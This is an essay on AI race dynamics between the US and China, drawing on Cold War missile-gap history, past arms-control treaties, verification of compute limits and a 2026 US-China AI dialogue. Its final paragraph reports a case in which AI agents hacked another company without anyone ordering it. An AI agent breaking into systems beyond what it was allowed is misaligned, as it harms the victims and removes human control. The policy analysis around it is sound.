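In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A secret American study, the Gaither Report, warned in November of a "missile gap". By the summer of 1958 the US Air Force and the Central Intelligence Agency expected several hundred Soviet ICBMs by 1960–61 at the latest, and thousands later in the decade. Such a force could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground.

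*Are you really in a race?* draws on the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on the problem at RAND. He and a colleague declined to join RAND's generous pension plan because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect. In 1961 Ellsberg learned that the Soviet Union had four ICBMs, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. A formal intelligence estimate that September gave a range of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, so even the corrected figure was probably too high. If Ellsberg's number is right, the 1958 forecast of Soviet ICBMs was wrong by a factor of at least fifty, compared with about two for the British Admiralty's forecast of German dreadnoughts in 1909.

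The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". Fearon's theory predicts this kind of bluffing. The bluff made the Soviet Union look stronger for a few years, but it helped persuade the United States to build missiles that the Soviet Union couldn't match.

*Are you really in a race?* suggests that the missile gap scare brought forward the build-up of ICBMs by about five years. That figure is a guess and may be too high, since the United States had already given its first ICBM programme top priority in 1955. The mistaken belief in a gap also probably doesn't explain the whole build-up, which continued after officials had discovered the error. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos. The Soviet Union built its own large force and passed the American number around 1970, about ten years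 after Americans had begun preparing for such a gap.

Correcting the mistake carried risks too. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, revealed in a speech that the United States knew how few long-range missiles the Soviet Union had. Khrushchev had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin four days earlier and may have taken the speech as a deliberate humiliation. A year later, with Soviet weakness now public, he took the very dangerous risk of putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for the shortage.

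The essay gives other examples of countries racing against a rival they had misjudged. American scientists hurried to build an atomic bomb before Germany, which decided in 1942 not to pursue a full programme. In the mid-1950s American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of one type of long-range bomber, but only 93 were ever built. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after 1972, partly because it wrongly assumed that the United States was breaking its promise to give up such weapons.

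These cases don't show that governments usually overestimate their rivals, because they were chosen as examples of mistaken races. The essay also mentions an underestimate: American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about ten years to build an atomic bomb, and it needed four. Underestimating a rival leaves a state unpleasantly surprised, but overestimating one may turn it into the rival the state feared. Rendall and colleagues see little public evidence that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and warn that American talk of a race could prompt it to try.

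The missile gap ended mostly because American satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in August 1960. ICBMs of that period were easy to find because each needed a large launch site with a railway line. Satellites can find a data centre just as easily, but their photographs can't show what the computers inside are doing.

### Whether it would be safer to hurry

Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when nobody is sure what rivals have or intend. She therefore argues that faster progress could make the world safer, provided rivals can track it through published tests, computing power and similar signs. She compares this period to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

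She also expects AGI to help. Governments could use it to simulate how an adversary would interpret a blockade or sanctions, and might agree on the likely consequences even if they agreed on nothing else. If both sides in Fearon's example trusted a simulation, they could replace their estimates of 0.65 and 0.40 with a shared 0.50 and then settle. But A wouldn't enter the flaw it had found in B's air defences into a shared simulation, so the simulation would leave out the main reason for A's confidence.

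Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who wrote another chapter of the same volume, thinks speed is the danger and argues that competition already makes companies skimp on safety. Outside experts used to have months to test some new models, but by 2025 they often had days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Brundage accepts that testers have become more efficient, but points out that companies still release models with faults that better testing could have caught.

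Brundage expects states under similar pressure to hand more decisions to machines. One result could be a *flash war*, in which automated systems on both sides react to each other and escalate before people can intervene. He takes the name from the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Another result could be an attack on a state that seemed about to gain an overwhelming lead. The Cold War powers had years to develop ideas such as mutual deterrence, but Brundage thinks AI could change the situation within weeks or months.

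As a rough illustration, suppose the period of ambiguity carries a 1% risk of a major war each year. The total risk is about 18% over twenty years and about 10% over ten, so halving the period would nearly halve the risk. But if hurrying doubled the yearly risk to 2%, the total over ten years would also be about 18%. Halving the period therefore reduces the risk of war only if hurrying less than doubles the yearly risk. This calculation leaves out accidents with the AI itself, which would be a further risk.

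Kreps and Brundage also disagree about how much time hurrying could save. She assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. He predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, hurrying could shorten the ambiguous period by at most a year or so, and the gain in the example would be about one percentage point.

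The history fits Kreps's argument less well than she suggests. The Cuban missile crisis came a year after both sides had learned who was ahead in missiles, and that knowledge may have contributed to it. AGI may not end the ambiguity either. Its arrival would show that such a system is possible, but generals would still disagree about what it could do in a war.

Kreps's case for openness is much stronger than her case for speed. Companies and governments can publish test results however fast they develop AI, and a race gives them more reason to hide what they have. She acknowledges that a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive could lose out, and suggests that states take small steps that others can check.

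### Limiting weapons that nobody understands yet

Governments have tried to limit new weapons before they knew what the weapons would do. At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, they agreed to stop launching projectiles and explosives from balloons, "or by other new methods of a similar nature", for five years. An American delegate, Captain William Crozier, had argued for the time limit. He thought that weapons dropped from the balloons of 1899 couldn't be aimed and would mostly kill people at random, but that later aircraft might strike accurately and make wars shorter.

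Uncertainty probably helped the 1899 Hague ban on bombing from the air to pass. No government knew whether aircraft would favour it or its enemies, so each had little to lose by giving them up as weapons for a while. By the next conference, in 1907, Germany had airships, France had airships and aeroplanes, and both could see some use for them. Britain and the United States signed a renewal, but Germany, France, Russia, Italy and Japan did not. In 1911 an Italian pilot dropped bombs on Ottoman troops in Libya. The original ban had expired by then, and it is hard to credit it with preventing bombing while it was in force, because hardly anyone had aircraft suited to the task.

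The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 mainly limited battleships, a weapon that admirals thought they understood. After the First World War, Britain, the United States and Japan were starting another race to build them. The treaty fixed the total tonnage of their largest ships in the ratio 5:5:3, gave smaller shares to France and Italy, and stopped most new battleship construction for ten years. It lasted until the end of 1936, two years after Japan gave notice that it would leave.

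The signatories were wrong about which ships would matter most. They also capped aircraft carriers, but well above what any of them had, and they let each other convert some half-built battleships and battlecruisers into carriers. Two of these conversions, Japan's *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor. The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so navies competed to build maximum-size cruisers until another treaty in 1930.

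A treaty can therefore work for years even if its negotiators misjudge the weapons, as long as each side can see whether the others are complying. Battleships meet this condition because they take years to build in shipyards that foreigners can watch. The misjudgement still determines where the competition goes next. The Hague ban, by contrast, was broad enough to cover inventions that governments hadn't imagined, but its time limit meant they were no longer bound as soon as those inventions became useful.

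### What inspectors could check

A large data centre is AI's closest equivalent to a battleship. Brundage notes that a few companies make most of the advanced chips and the machines that produce them, and that big clusters of chips need a lot of electricity. A treaty could limit the computing power used to train any one model, and inspectors could monitor chip sales and power supplies.

He also describes the gaps. A company can rent a data centre in another country, which makes it hard to tell who controls the chips. Knowing where the chips are doesn't reveal what they are computing. Better algorithms also reduce the computing that developers need. If the requirement for a given ability fell by half each year, a limit that blocked the ability today would have to fall to an eighth of its current level in three years to keep blocking it. A cap on computing could also push competition into algorithms,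 which are much harder to see, much as the cap on battleships pushed it into cruisers.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) shows that inspectors have no instrument for AI equivalent to the neutron detectors used to verify a 1987 missile treaty. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart because their warheads gave off different patterns of neutrons. Researchers are trying to work out what goes on inside neural networks, but their methods don't yet give results that all experts would accept. A target-recognition program may also contain much the same code as one that sorts holiday photographs.

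In the volume with Kreps and Brundage, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say that this puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Inspectors would have to look so deeply into a country's computers that they would learn its military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel and agree to make military AI recognisable, for instance with separate hardware or digital watermarks. Companies that joined would get access to valuable government contracts. The agreement would make peacetime inspection easier, but it wouldn't stop an army from using civilian systems during a war.

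Even imperfect inspection could help a lot by providing evidence that a rival has really stopped. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a model of competing AI firms, each firm would like to stop when the risk of disaster is high compared with its profits, but only if its rivals stop too. When firms can't see clearly whether the others have stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the others will give up first. Evidence that a rival has stopped is different from evidence about how good its AI is, which is the kind that the race models mainly find dangerous to reveal in a close contest.

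Some promises need less inspection because states have their own reasons to keep them. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. Neither government could check the other's launch system, but both had reason to prevent a computer from starting a nuclear war by mistake. Either government would be most tempted to break the promise if it began to fear that an attack could kill its leaders before they could order retaliation.

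A broad treaty seems a long way off. Yang (2026), in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*, reports that Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, called a global convention on military AI unrealistic for now. He said at the end of June that countries broadly agreed on keeping human control over the use of force. About three months later, American and Russian diplomats had a provision on human control removed from a UN draft, so the agreement may have been weaker than he thought.

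Geiss would like the United States and China to agree not to cross technical thresholds defined by scientists. The pause would depend on what AI can do rather than on a date, which is one improvement on the Hague ban. But scientists would have to define the thresholds before anyone has seen the systems that might cross them, and someone would have to check secret laboratories for such systems. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for formal limits and suggest starting with confidence-building measures, such as exchanging information about military AI research.

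### Preparing for any outcome

A government can also prepare on its own, without a treaty or a reliable forecast. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) proposes that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, however AI develops. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. The paper doesn't present this as a plan for winning the race or slowing it down.

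These preparations could calm a race because a state that has protected itself has less to fear from falling behind. In the table at the start of this section, suppose they raise the state's payoff from 0 to 1.5 when it holds back and its rival builds up. The state would then build up only if it thought the chance of a rival build-up was above two thirds, instead of one third. It could wait for better information before reacting to a rumour, which would have been useful in 1958.

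RAND has also published an argument that resilience could become a strategic advantage if damaging AI incidents become common, because a country that recovers quickly from failures can risk using AI more widely. On this view, resilience is worth investing in whether AI's effects are forecast to arrive slowly or rapidly, though how much to invest still depends on the forecast.

The security dilemma applies to resilience too. If the United States made its data centres sabotage-proof, China would lose one way of stopping an American project that frightened it. Beijing might see this as preparation for a sprint, even if Washington called it resilience. Protecting hospitals, power stations and nuclear command systems has much less of this drawback, or none. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances between the rivals.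 This might deal with the problem, but it requires the cooperation that Rideout was meant to do without.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for talking to China about AI incidents, along with a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". According to the American account, reported by Axios and Reuters, both sides agreed to that name. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day. In early October the arrangement was still mostly a commitment to talk, with the next exchange due by November.

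A hotline between governments doesn't limit any weapon, so it needs no inspectors and no agreement about what AI will do. It could ease the suspicion that drives the security dilemma by letting one government ask the other about something alarming before responding. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled. Brundage warns that a hotline may be too slow for a flash war unless governments prepare, for example by agreeing who may halt an automated system while the leaders talk.

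An AI incident may also be harder to explain than a stray aircraft. Rendall and colleagues cite a case from July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. If agents like these broke into a Chinese ministry, Washington could use the channel to say that nobody had ordered the attack. Beijing would have to decide whether to believe this, knowing that a government that had ordered the attack would also deny it.
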